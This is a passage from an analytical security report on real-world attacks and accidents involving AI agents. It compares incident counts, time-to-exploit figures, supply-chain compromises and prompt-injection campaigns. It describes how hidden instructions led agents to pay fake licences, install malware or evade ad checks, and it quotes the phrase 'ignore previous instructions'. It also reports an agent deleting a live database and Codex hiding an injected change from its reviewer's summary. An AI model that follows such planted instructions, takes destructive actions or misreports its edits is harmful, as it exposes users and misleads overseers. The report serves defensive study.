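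Counting incidents also treats small and large losses alike. PocketOS's cloud provider restored all its data, and Lemkin had also recovered his. Another agent in Wang and colleagues' catalogue accidentally gave away cryptocurrency worth $441,000. The registry records a malware campaign once, however many people it affects. A single attack with thousands of victims could do more harm than all the deleted databases in the catalogue combined, but neither team has enough information about losses to compare the totals.

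### What happens when attackers adapt

Nobody is trying to get round a safeguard against accidents. Once Replit has separated its test and live databases, for example, agents running tests on one cannot wipe the other. Attackers do adapt to defences, so today's low number of harmful prompt injections may not last.

ROGUE-AI's tests are weak evidence about this future risk because its prompt injections were based on published cases. Twelve replications of EchoLeak and other known exploits against real products caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, a model that resists old attacks may still fail against new ones.

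Wang and colleagues rewrote some of their scenarios to get past particular checks, such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits. The five models had caused harm in 2% to 5% of runs with such checks in place. They caused harm in 10% to 43% of runs in the rewritten versions, which covered fewer scenarios. Many of the checks had looked for one form of an action, and the new version reached the same result another way.

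A different remedy worked well mainly against accidents. In scenarios where models almost always failed, Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would erase the live database. Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs, but other models still did so in up to 62% of runs. A note of the same length on another subject barely helped. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a developer who knew that the tests erased live data would probably fix the tests instead.

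The balance between accidents and attacks has already changed quickly. Among the 199 incidents, which include demonstrations and evaluations, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. The balance could change again, and companies that respond only to the latest totals could be slow to adapt.

Some precautions are useful whether attacks or agents' own errors increase faster. A thief who found PocketOS's token could have deleted the same database the agent did, so limiting the token's excessive permissions would have protected the company from both. In Wang and colleagues' tests, requiring a simulated user's approval prevented all harm, with and without an attacker, but GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks under that requirement.

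## How soon after release attacks arrive

An agent can delete the wrong database by accident on its first day in use, but an attack happens only once someone targets it. In the spring of 2026, attackers tried to exploit newly published flaws in three pieces of AI software within 10 to 20 hours. Another serious flaw, in a popular program for building agents, had no known exploitation attempts for months. These times are measured from the disclosure or repair of a flaw, not from the product's release, so they are only indirect evidence about how attackers treat new products.

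### Four intervals

| Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Release to first demonstration | How quickly researchers show that an attack works |
| Release to first attack attempt | How quickly real attackers try |
| Release to first realised harm | How quickly someone suffers a loss |
| Disclosure to first exploitation (time to exploit) | How quickly attackers use a flaw once it is public |

Suppose a company releases an agent on 1 January 2025, and a researcher publishes a working prompt injection two days later. On 1 February 2026 the company discloses a separate flaw in the agent's login page. Attackers try to exploit it ten hours later, and on 10 February they steal a customer's data. The first demonstration came 2 days after release, the first attempt 396 days after and the first harm 405 days after, but the time to exploit, counted from the flaw's disclosure, was ten hours. A journalist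 could therefore accurately report either that attackers struck within hours or that the product went more than a year without an attack.

By the 2010 study's measure, this agent would have had a honeymoon of only two days, even though attackers took another year to arrive.

Attack and release dates are often uncertain. Counting EchoLeak from its discovery instead of its disclosure, for example, shortens the interval by five months. Someone may also have demonstrated an attack before the earliest known demonstration. A release date can be unclear when a company starts with a few invited testers and opens the product to everyone later.

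### Three attacks within a day

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. On 17 March 2026 an advisory on the code-sharing site GitHub described a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without a password. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit the flaw came about 20 hours later. Sysdig, which sells cloud security products, had set up honeypots running the vulnerable software within hours of the advisory.

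Nobody had published a working exploit by then, but the advisory contained enough detail to build one. Attempts to exploit the flaw came from six internet addresses in the first 48 hours. Sysdig thinks one operator probably controlled four of them, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. The earliest attempts only checked whether the server was vulnerable. About 25 hours after the advisory, an attacker copied the server's settings, where passwords and keys are usually stored, for the first time.

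Three weeks later, attackers were faster with Marimo, a notebook program data scientists use to write and run Python code. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports an attempt to exploit the flaw 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. The intruder returned several times and took decoy cloud credentials. Another 125 IP addresses probed the honeypots in the first 12 hours, but none of them used the flaw.

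Sysdig suggests that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into exploits. The Marimo attack is weak evidence for this, because the flaw was a remote terminal with no login check, and anyone who had read the advisory only needed to connect to it. Sysdig also judged that the intruder was exploring by hand.

The third program, LMDeploy, runs language models on a server and can fetch images from web addresses that users supply. It did not check those addresses, so an outsider could make the server contact machines on its owner's private network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports an attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page on 21 April. But LMDeploy's own project page had carried an advisory since 18 April, more than 84 hours before the attack.

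Sysdig prefers the later date because project-level advisories are hard to search for. The later date is reasonable for measuring how much warning most users had, but less suitable for measuring an attacker's speed, because an attacker who watched the project's page would have had three more days to prepare. Sysdig set up its LMDeploy honeypot only after the second advisory, so it could not have recorded an earlier attempt.

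### Months for Flowise

Flowise, another open-source program for building AI agents, had a flaw that received the maximum severity score of 10. It let an attacker run code through the part of the program that connects to MCP servers. SecurityWeek reports that Flowise's makers fixed the flaw in a version released in September 2025, and that the security company VulnCheck later saw the first attempts to exploit it.

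VulnCheck traced those attempts to a single address on the Starlink satellite network, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*. VulnCheck also found 12,000 to 15,000 copies of Flowise reachable over the internet. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists Flowise among the AI products with flaws whose exploitation became known in the first half of 2026, which suggests a gap of three to ten months.

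| Software | Start of the interval | First recorded attempt | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Advisory, 17 March 2026, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | 19 hours 59 minutes |
| Marimo | Advisory, 8 April 2026, 21:50 | 9 April, 07:31 | 9 hours 41 minutes |
| LMDeploy | Project's advisory, 18 April 2026, 15:09 | 22 April, 03:35 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| LMDeploy | Main GitHub advisory, 21 April 2026, 15:04 | 22 April, 03:35 | 12 hours 31 minutes |
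| Flowise | Fixed version, September 2025 | First half of 2026 | About 3 to 10 months |

(Times are in UTC.)

Flowise may have lasted longer before it was attacked because exploiting its flaw required an API token, whereas the Langflow and Marimo flaws required no login. Flowise's makers stressed that a token was all an attacker needed, but even that requirement rules out anyone just scanning the internet for open servers, which fits the work-averse model.

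Only Langflow and Flowise are tools for building agents. Marimo and LMDeploy are related software that often holds the same kinds of keys and cloud credentials, so the attacks on them show more about how attackers treat AI infrastructure than about how they treat agents. None of the four attacks needed prompt injection.

### What honeypots can miss

A honeypot records only when attackers first reach that decoy. They may have reached a real server earlier, especially in the hours before Sysdig's decoys were running, so the true times to exploit could be shorter than those in the table. The decoys had no customers or real data, and Sysdig identifies no company that lost anything in the three attacks, so under the terms used for EchoLeak they count as attack attempts, not realised harm.

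The speed of these attacks also gave Sysdig a reason to write about the flaws. If it had watched ten similar flaws for a month and seen no attacks, the result would have been useful but made a less attractive article. Its three cases therefore show that attackers can move within hours, but they don't establish that this is usual.

The US government agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists flaws it accepts attackers have used. CISA added the Marimo flaw on 23 April 2026, according to GCVE (2026), two weeks after the first attempt on Sysdig's honeypot. The same record cites Sysdig's article, so CISA may have relied on Sysdig's observation.

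CISA had not added the new Langflow flaw to its catalogue when Sysdig published its findings on 19 March, or the LMDeploy flaw by 22 April. That does little to discredit Sysdig's reports, because the catalogue often lacks flaws that attackers are already using. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable computers to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws on these machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. VulnCheck also watched attackers break into Langflow through two other flaws that were not in the catalogue, collect credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

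### How an average can be negative

Some widely quoted figures for all software are even lower than ten hours. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures of 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024.

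Mandiant counts from the release of a patch, so if attackers use a flaw 20 days before the patch comes out, the interval is minus 20 days. A flaw that attackers use before its maker has a fix is called a zero-day.

A few long-running zero-days can pull the mean below zero. Suppose attackers use five flaws 60 days before, 20 days before, 5 days after, 10 days after and 30 days after their patches. The mean is minus seven days:

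(−60 − 20 + 5 + 10 + 30) ÷ 5 = −7

Attackers exploited three of the five flaws only after the patch, and the median was five days after it. The mean of seven days before the patch therefore doesn't show that attackers exploit most flaws before a fix exists.

The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, but many attackers used them only after the patches came out. At least two groups exploited the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches, and three more did so afterwards. Time to exploit records only the first attack, and a company that patched promptly could still have avoided the later ones.

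### VulnCheck's figures for all software

VulnCheck's figures look very different. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examines 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 and reports a median time to exploit of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw's record is published under a CVE, the standard reference number for published flaws. In *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), Garrity describes this date as a stand-in for when defenders often learn of the flaw.

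VulnCheck's breakdown makes it possible to see where the change came from. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the same day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
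| 2 to 4 years | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The share of flaws exploited within the first 31 days hardly changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median fell mainly because more flaws came under attack between one month and one year after publication and fewer after two to four years. Garrity's description of flaws being exploited faster overall is true of the median, but exploitation within hours did not become more common in general. The share exploited by the day of publication rose in 2025 and then returned to its 2024 level of 23.6%.

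VulnCheck and Mandiant must be averaging different kinds of samples. In VulnCheck's data for 2026, the 55 flaws more than four years old would alone add over 160 days to the mean. Mandiant's average probably gives much more weight to recent flaws and to the zero-days behind serious break-ins. Flaws in website software made up a third of VulnCheck's total.

Sysdig cites a third set of figures, from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's median of 120 days for 2025 unless the two projects choose or date flaws very differently. Combining figures like these into one trend would be misleading.

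The Marimo case shows how much the starting point affects the measured time to attack. Sysdig reports that the flaw had no CVE number when the attack began. VulnCheck's measure would therefore place the attack before the CVE's publication, even though the advisory had been public for almost ten hours. An attack that counts as early by this measure doesn't always mean that the attacker knew about the flaw before the public did.

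AI products accounted for 28 of VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws. Garrity lists security tools, developer tools, device management platforms and desktop applications, but not AI products, as the categories that attackers appeared to exploit faster than others. VulnCheck's data are better evidence of the typical speed of attacks on AI software than the three honeypot cases, because VulnCheck did not select the flaws for their speed. But 28 flaws is a small sample, and the AI category mixes agents with model servers and other tools.

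Much of this evidence also leaves out hosted agents. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can fix a flaw without releasing a patch or, in many cases, publishing a CVE record. Time-to-exploit figures may then omit an attack on that flaw, even if it caused harm.

### OpenClaw and the limits of counting flaws

By the middle of 2026, attackers had exploited at least one flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. VulnCheck lists OpenClaw among the AI products with exploited flaws, and also among the products in which attackers exploited a flaw found with the help of AI. It does not say how many people were affected.

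Researchers have found far more flaws than that. *Don't swing at everything* (2026), from Cisco's threat research arm Talos, searched CVE records for AI-related words and counted 452 for the year so far. Adding "openclaw", the name of a single product, produced another 536, more than half of the combined total. Talos treats this as a warning that such counts depend heavily on the choice of search words, and it is considering whether to stop publishing them.

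The 536 records measure the attention of people who look for flaws and report them, not attacks, and many flaws will never interest a criminal. Across all software, VulnCheck added about 1.4 entries to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 new CVE records in the first half of 2026.

Counts of vulnerabilities can also understate the danger. Someone who publishes a malicious skill for an agent like OpenClaw does not need to exploit a vulnerability, because users install the skill themselves. Such an attack could have thousands of victims without adding a CVE record. Dating the first attack on OpenClaw would therefore require a history of its skills as well as its code. Counting victims would require evidence that people ran the malicious skills, not just download counts, since some downloads come from researchers and automated scanners.

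### Speed, popularity and familiarity

Attackers took longer to try the Langflow flaw than those in Marimo and LMDeploy, even though Langflow was the most popular of the three on GitHub. It had more than 145,000 stars, which are bookmarks that users leave on a project, compared with about 20,000 for Marimo and 7,798 for LMDeploy. Attackers therefore don't seem to choose targets simply by number of users, and Sysdig concludes that less popular software is no safer.

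That claim goes too far, because stars are a poor measure of how many servers an attacker can reach, and the time of the first attempt is weak evidence of how many people are attacking. Popularity could still affect the number of later attacks, which matters more to most owners than who attacked first.

The fast attacks also fit the economic model if it accounts for how much work an attack takes to build. When an advisory describes a flaw that attackers can exploit with one request and no password, building the attack takes almost no work, so a few victims are enough to make it worthwhile. Each victim may also be valuable, since these programs often hold keys to cloud accounts and paid AI services. The number of users should matter more for attacks that take a lot of work to build, such as an EchoLeak-style attack on a particular assistant.

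Time to exploit is measured from when a vulnerability becomes public, which is when the honeymoon after a product's release ends. Headlines about exploitation within hours are therefore weaker evidence against the honeymoon view than they seem.

These cases test Clark and colleagues' explanation that unfamiliarity slows attackers down. Langflow was familiar to attackers, since CISA had listed an earlier flaw in it in May 2025. Marimo was not a common target, yet attackers tried its flaw in half the time they took with Langflow. Once a detailed advisory is published, attackers know where to look and don't have to learn the rest of the program. Unfamiliarity may delay the discovery of a flaw, but it seems to offer little protection afterwards.

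This matters most for people who install updates themselves. Sysdig puts the median time organisations take to deploy a patch at about 20 days, which would have left most of them open to all three fast attacks. CISA now recommends fixing some of the most dangerous flaws within three days, but even that would have been too late for the first attempts on Langflow and Marimo. Keeping the server off the public internet would have protected its owner from both.

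### What a sample chosen at launch would settle

To measure how soon attacks follow release, researchers could list every agent released in a given quarter as it launches and track each one for two years. They would record the first demonstration of an attack, the first attempted attack and the first harm, and keep agents that nobody attacked in the sample. Tracking these agents would also be a fair test of whether attackers follow users.

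Leaving out the agents that nobody attacked can greatly change the median delay. Suppose 20 agents are released in the same month, and attackers target five of them 10, 20, 30, 60 and 200 days after release. The median delay among those five is 30 days. If nobody targets the other 15 within a year, the median for all 20 is longer than a year. A writer who collects examples from the news will find only the five and conclude that attacks arrive in about a month.

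A similar bias arises because AI agents are new. An agent that came out two months ago can only have been attacked within two months of its release. If many products in a list are that new, the known delays will be short even if most attacks come much later. Statisticians can correct for this by counting each agent only for the time it has been under observation.

A sample like this could also separate the two historical views, which is hard now because products usually gain users as they age. If attackers follow users and money, they should prefer agents with more users or more valuable access among those of the same age. If there is a honeymoon, newer agents should be attacked less than older ones with similar access and numbers of users. If attempts mostly begin within days of a published demonstration, whatever the agent's age or popularity, disclosure is the better predictor.

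Researchers would still miss thefts that the victims never noticed, and outsiders cannot easily monitor an assistant that runs on its maker's servers. For agents that people install themselves, researchers could set up decoy installations, known as honeypots, on the day of release instead of waiting for an advisory. These would record attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed. If a honeypot recorded no attacks for a year, that would also be evidence about how soon attacks follow a release.

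## Which weaknesses attackers have used

The first attackers to reach Langflow, Marimo and LMDeploy exploited ordinary programming mistakes and did not need to deceive a language model. The best-documented losses among companies that use AI products also came from methods older than agents, such as stolen tokens and malicious software packages. Attackers have started to write instructions for the agents themselves, but they often combine these with older attacks, and there is much less evidence that the instructions have caused harm.

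An attack method is old if it would still work on the same product without its language model, even when the victim is an AI company. It is specific to agents if a model has to read the attacker's text and act on it. Some attacks combine both kinds of method, for example when a criminal gets in with a stolen password and then gives orders to an agent on the machine.

### Four hostile components

In July 2025, an attacker added an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources to Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that programmers had installed nearly a million times as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon keeps the extension's code in a public repository, and said the attacker got in with a token that had broader permissions than it needed. Amazon then unknowingly sent the altered version to users.

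Amazon reported that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that the code changed nothing in customers' systems. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the code was deliberately harmless and was meant to embarrass Amazon over its security. The attempted attack caused no known harm, and nobody knows how many agents would have followed a working version.

The attacker did not really need the agent, because someone who can alter an extension on that many computers can delete files with a few lines of ordinary code. A prompt may still be useful for avoiding detection, since it is plain English and security software mostly looks for suspicious programs.

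The attack on Nx a month later did cause harm. The attackers obtained the publishing token through a flaw in the project's automated build process. On 26 August 2025 they released altered packages, which stayed online for about five hours. The malicious code gave orders to coding agents and also copied GitHub tokens and other credentials by itself. It then posted the stolen material in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. The security company Wiz found more than a thousand GitHub tokens there that still worked.

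It is unclear how much of this the agents found. Kaspersky describes agents that refused the task or ran slowly, which suggests that the attackers could not rely on them. Without any agents, the attackers would still have had the tokens their own code collected, but they might have missed files with unusual names, which an agent can recognise from their contents.

The next component was postmark-mcp, a tool that let agents send messages through Postmark, a service companies use for automated email. Someone unconnected to Postmark published it in 2025 on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The first fifteen versions worked as promised, but in September the publisher added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address.

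Koi Security, which discovered the change, estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of them led to active use. Koi identified no victim, so the theft of real emails is likely but unconfirmed.

When the agent called the tool to send an email, the tool also sent an extra copy, so this attack did not require deceiving a model. An ordinary mail program built on the same package would have leaked the same messages. Demand for new MCP tools brought the publisher users, but gaining users' trust and then changing the product is a familiar method.

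LiteLLM is a program that passes requests from a company's software to AI models from many providers, so it often holds a key for each provider. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public library of Python code. They had obtained the project's publishing credentials through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the machines they were installed on.

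PyPI blocked the packages within hours. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed a security incident linked to the attack the following week. The number of victims is unknown. The attackers did not give instructions to any agent, and the same code would have worked in any popular Python package.

### Malware that gives orders to coding agents

Other malware authors have used the agents they find on a victim's machine. Tenable, a security company, analysed a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud that spreads through npm, PyPI and other code libraries. The worm steals credentials and looks for the settings files of coding agents such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. It adds a command to each file so that the malware starts again whenever the developer opens a session. This abuses a feature of the agent product and doesn't require a model to process any instructions.

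Prompt injection succeeded in at least one reported case. *Post-mortem* (2026), by the software firm CodingEagles, describes a malicious npm package that used prompt injection to take over the firm's coding agent and spread harmful code to at least eight projects. The firm links the package to North Korean hackers. FixVibeCode, a blog, relays a case from the security company Field Effect in which a hostile code repository led a coding agent to download and run a password stealer.

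The first account is the victim's own reconstruction and the other is second-hand, so neither is as well documented as the theft from Nx users. But Wang and colleagues also found two harmful cases of prompt injection among their 72 incidents, so the technique has harmed at least some real users.

Even when an agent obeys an attacker's instructions, the attacker may gain little beyond what they could already do. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which researchers gave Codex a hostile software library. The library wrote instructions for Codex, which then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary for the human reviewer. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses.

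OpenAI is right about theft, because someone whose code is already running on a machine can usually steal from it without an agent. Its argument is less convincing for the false summary. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary would unknowingly approve the delay, and the library could not have misled the reviewer this way without the agent.

### Tokens stolen from Drift

Companies use Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat product, to talk to potential customers on their websites. To record these conversations, Drift held OAuth tokens for the companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to export data from those accounts. Google, which investigated the theft, said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

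The attackers searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys, which people sometimes include in messages to customer support. Some of the companies whose research appears in this section, including Zscaler, Tenable and Palo Alto Networks, confirmed that they were victims.

An investigation for Salesloft found that intruders had been in its GitHub account between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Salesloft did not explain how they first got into the GitHub account, and the total value of what they took from customers is unknown.

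The attackers could open the records with the tokens, without sending the chatbot anything. The tokens would have worked even if people had answered Drift's chats instead of a model, so the method is old. Drift's chatbot also had much less freedom to act than a coding agent.

The theft is still relevant because agents need the same kind of token. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems increasingly connect to data stores, credentials and business processes, and that attackers can use these connections to move from one system to another. A supplier that holds tokens for hundreds of customers is also a more valuable target than most of those customers individually.

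### Wiz's decoy servers

Wiz also studied attacks on internet-exposed honeypots running LiteLLM, Flowise, Langflow and other AI software, and reported the results in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*.

Many of the weaknesses were familiar. LiteLLM failed to reject invalid tokens, so anyone who presented one got full access to its MCP tools. Its feature for testing a connection to an MCP server also ran whatever command the tester supplied. Attackers used this to install cryptocurrency-mining software and made the test appear to succeed.

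CISA added the second flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. Wiz notes that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with one in another component, which lets attackers in without a login. Those attacks may have harmed real companies, but Wiz's own observations come only from decoys.

The attackers adapted to AI software mostly after they had broken in. They read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because it was not in a file on the disk. This required some knowledge of how LiteLLM works. They also asked servers which model each was connected to, and Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the key or use the model at the owner's expense. On the Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a mining program in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder.

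Wiz describes a method called blind prompt injection, which seems specific to agents. The attacker sends an agent an instruction to run a command that contacts the attacker's server. Because the attacker cannot see the agent's reply, they use this contact to confirm that the agent ran the command. Wiz reports such attacks on LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED. In the successful ones, the attackers installed cryptocurrency mining software.

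However, Wiz did not capture the prompts. It reconstructed a likely version from the commands that ran on the decoys and from published guides to prompt injection. Ordinary flaws could have produced similar records. Attackers have run code on Flowise servers without using prompt injection, and Node-RED, a general automation tool, lets anyone who can edit a workflow add a step that runs a command. Wiz may well be right, but a captured prompt would make its case much stronger.

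The study gives no total number of attacks, so it can't show whether blind prompt injection was common or rare. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers made nearly 10,000 attempts on a separate network of AI honeypots, and that they exploited a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. These attempts also targeted decoys, and one attacker can make thousands of attempts.

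Most companies' MCP servers are harder to reach than a honeypot. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Wiz found MCP servers in at least 80% of cloud environments, but only 5% of environments had one exposed to the internet. At most about one in 16 environments with an MCP server was therefore open to direct attack over the internet. An attack through a package or an email could still reach the others.

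### Instructions hidden on web pages

The PayPal instruction that Forcepoint found on a website is one of ten that Sewani describes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Another tells AI systems to delete what appears to be a backup folder, one requests a secret API key, one directs agents to a website's administration page, and one is meant to route a donation to a payment link. Sewani does not report that any agent obeyed any of the ten.

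Some of the ten look more like jokes or protests by the websites' owners than crimes. One tells AI systems that copyright law forbids them to discuss the page and that they should write a poem about corn. Another asks them to credit the site's author and use the word "cows" repeatedly. The request for an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Another instruction has the label "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise, although the instruction could be a joke.

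Forcepoint found these pages by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Sewani acknowledges that the same phrases appear in articles that warn about prompt injection, so a person has to judge each match. He concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". The instructions were meant to make this happen, but the ten examples contain no evidence that it did.

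*Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, has a more convincing example of criminal intent. A page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments also contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the ad. The scammers made some of this text invisible, encoded some of it, and repeated the request in several languages in case a filter caught the English version.

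Unit 42 first reported this page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known attempt of its kind. It knows of no advertisement checker in real use that the method has fooled. But the scammer tried 24 variations, so they evidently expected some AI system to read the page.

The other examples include a fake betting site with instructions for AI systems to recommend it and a personal website with instructions to write the word "cabbage" five million times. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Data destruction accounted for 14.2%, and getting past content checks for 9.5%.

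Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, partly because defenders can rarely see which instructions work. It therefore gives a critical rating to a hidden comment that tells AI systems to delete their databases, even if no agent with a database ever reads it. The ratings are reasonable for deciding which pages to block, but they do not measure damage.

Adding up different companies' examples would also count some websites twice. The site with the PayPal instruction appears in both Forcepoint's and Unit 42's lists. Unit 42 also lists a running-shoe sales page that belongs to one of the campaigns Zscaler later described.

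### Zscaler's two campaigns

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes clearly fraudulent websites. In the first campaign, attackers published documentation for a nonexistent Python library and filled the page with keywords to push it up the search results. In hidden text, they told agents that the only way to fix an error was to buy a $3 licence. Ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites.

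The page offered the same fake licence to human developers. Fake documentation and manipulated search results are old methods. By adding hidden text, the attackers could use the same website to try to defraud agents too, with little extra work.

Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent it built, which had a payment tool with no spending limit and instructions to operate independently. The test used no real money. Four models paid, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family. These payments are not evidence of actual victims. The test also can't show what share of real agents would pay, because people don't use the 26 models equally and agents without a payment tool can't pay.

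The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency investments, with instructions for AI systems to treat the copy as the official site. When Zscaler also showed the models the real site, none of them trusted the fake. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Zscaler did not report that anyone lost money from this campaign either.

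Zscaler describes its laboratory results as "measurable real-world impact", which blurs the difference between a demonstration and harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, goes further and states in an AI-generated summary that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". But the only payments Zscaler found in the attackers' wallet were for larger sums, possibly from earlier scams. A researcher who counted incidents from such summaries would record a loss for which there is no evidence.

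### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that a real user's agent had started to follow a malicious instruction. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the instruction was in a file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers normally put an AGENTS.md file in a project's folder to tell coding agents how to work on it. This file was disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines and targeted Codex.

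An agent tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package, but Forever's software blocked the installation, so the case remains an attempted attack. Mynavi News dates Forever's report to 22 October. The case is stronger evidence than a hostile web page because an agent outside a laboratory acted on hostile text.

Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a compromised website. Browsers often let a website save a file to Downloads without a click, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer confirmed this with a harmless file. The explanation is therefore plausible, but Forever has not identified the website.

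Forever then tested the file on Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too.

For Claude Code, the researchers had to write a different file, which redirected the agent's traffic through a server they controlled and captured the user's login token. This worked about half the time. TechRadar reports that the customer's file also stole session tokens, but Help Net Security describes the token theft as part of the researchers' demonstration.

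This attack depends on the agent more than the attacks on Amazon Q and Nx did. An operating system normally requires the user's approval before it runs a program from the internet, but not for a text file. The agent turns the text into a command, which bypasses a protection that had worked for years. The final step was still old, because function-color was part of an npm campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

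Codex obeys an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, so OpenAI could stop it from trusting Downloads, or make it ask before following a file the user did not write. Forever, which sells software that monitors agents, is therefore too lenient when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents are meant to follow such files. Forever says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, though they may not be typical users.

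Agents can also install malware when nobody has planted an instruction. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes a study of 8,265 files that websites provide to help AI systems use the sites. The researchers found 120 files that named software packages or web domains nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one, and dozens more followed.

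That was a demonstration, but a criminal has used the same weakness. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports that someone registered a package name mentioned in a file on the site of Clerk, a software company, and distributed malware under it. Clerk has fixed the file, and it is not known whether anyone was infected. Registering a name that others will request by mistake is an old trick. A developer might notice that the package is new and has no other users, but an agent may install it without checking.

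Some attackers publish components written for agents from the start. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* describes malicious skills, which have also appeared among add-ons for OpenClaw.

### New targets, mostly old methods

| Case | Date | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | July 2025 | Both | Attempt |
| Nx | August 2025 | Both | Realised harm |
| Salesloft Drift | August 2025 | Old | Realised harm |
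| postmark-mcp | September 2025 | Old | Attempt, with harm likely but unconfirmed |
| LiteLLM packages | March 2026 | Old | Realised harm |
| Wiz's honeypots, server flaws | 2026 | Old | Attempts on decoys |
| Wiz's honeypots, blind prompt injection | 2026 | Agent-specific, if Wiz's reconstruction is right | Attempts on decoys |
| Forcepoint's ten instructions | 2026 | Agent-specific | Attempts at most |
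| Unit 42's cases | December 2025 to March 2026 | Mostly agent-specific | Attempts, including some pranks |
| Zscaler's two campaigns | 2026 | Both | Attempts |
| AGENTS.md file | October 2026 | Both | Attempt, blocked |

All three cases with confirmed harm would have caused losses even if no model had followed an instruction. Agents are therefore a new kind of target mainly because of the keys and access that they and the software around them hold. A program like LiteLLM collects keys that a company might otherwise keep in several places, and Drift had access to hundreds of companies' records. An attacker can usually get those keys without learning anything about language models.

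Attackers enter other cloud systems in the same ways. Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) found that 80% of documented cloud intrusions in 2025 began with software vulnerabilities, exposed secrets or misconfigurations. Another 7% began with a supply-chain compromise. A company with a perfect prompt-injection filter would still have been open to the attacks on Drift and LiteLLM if it had neglected its tokens and packages.

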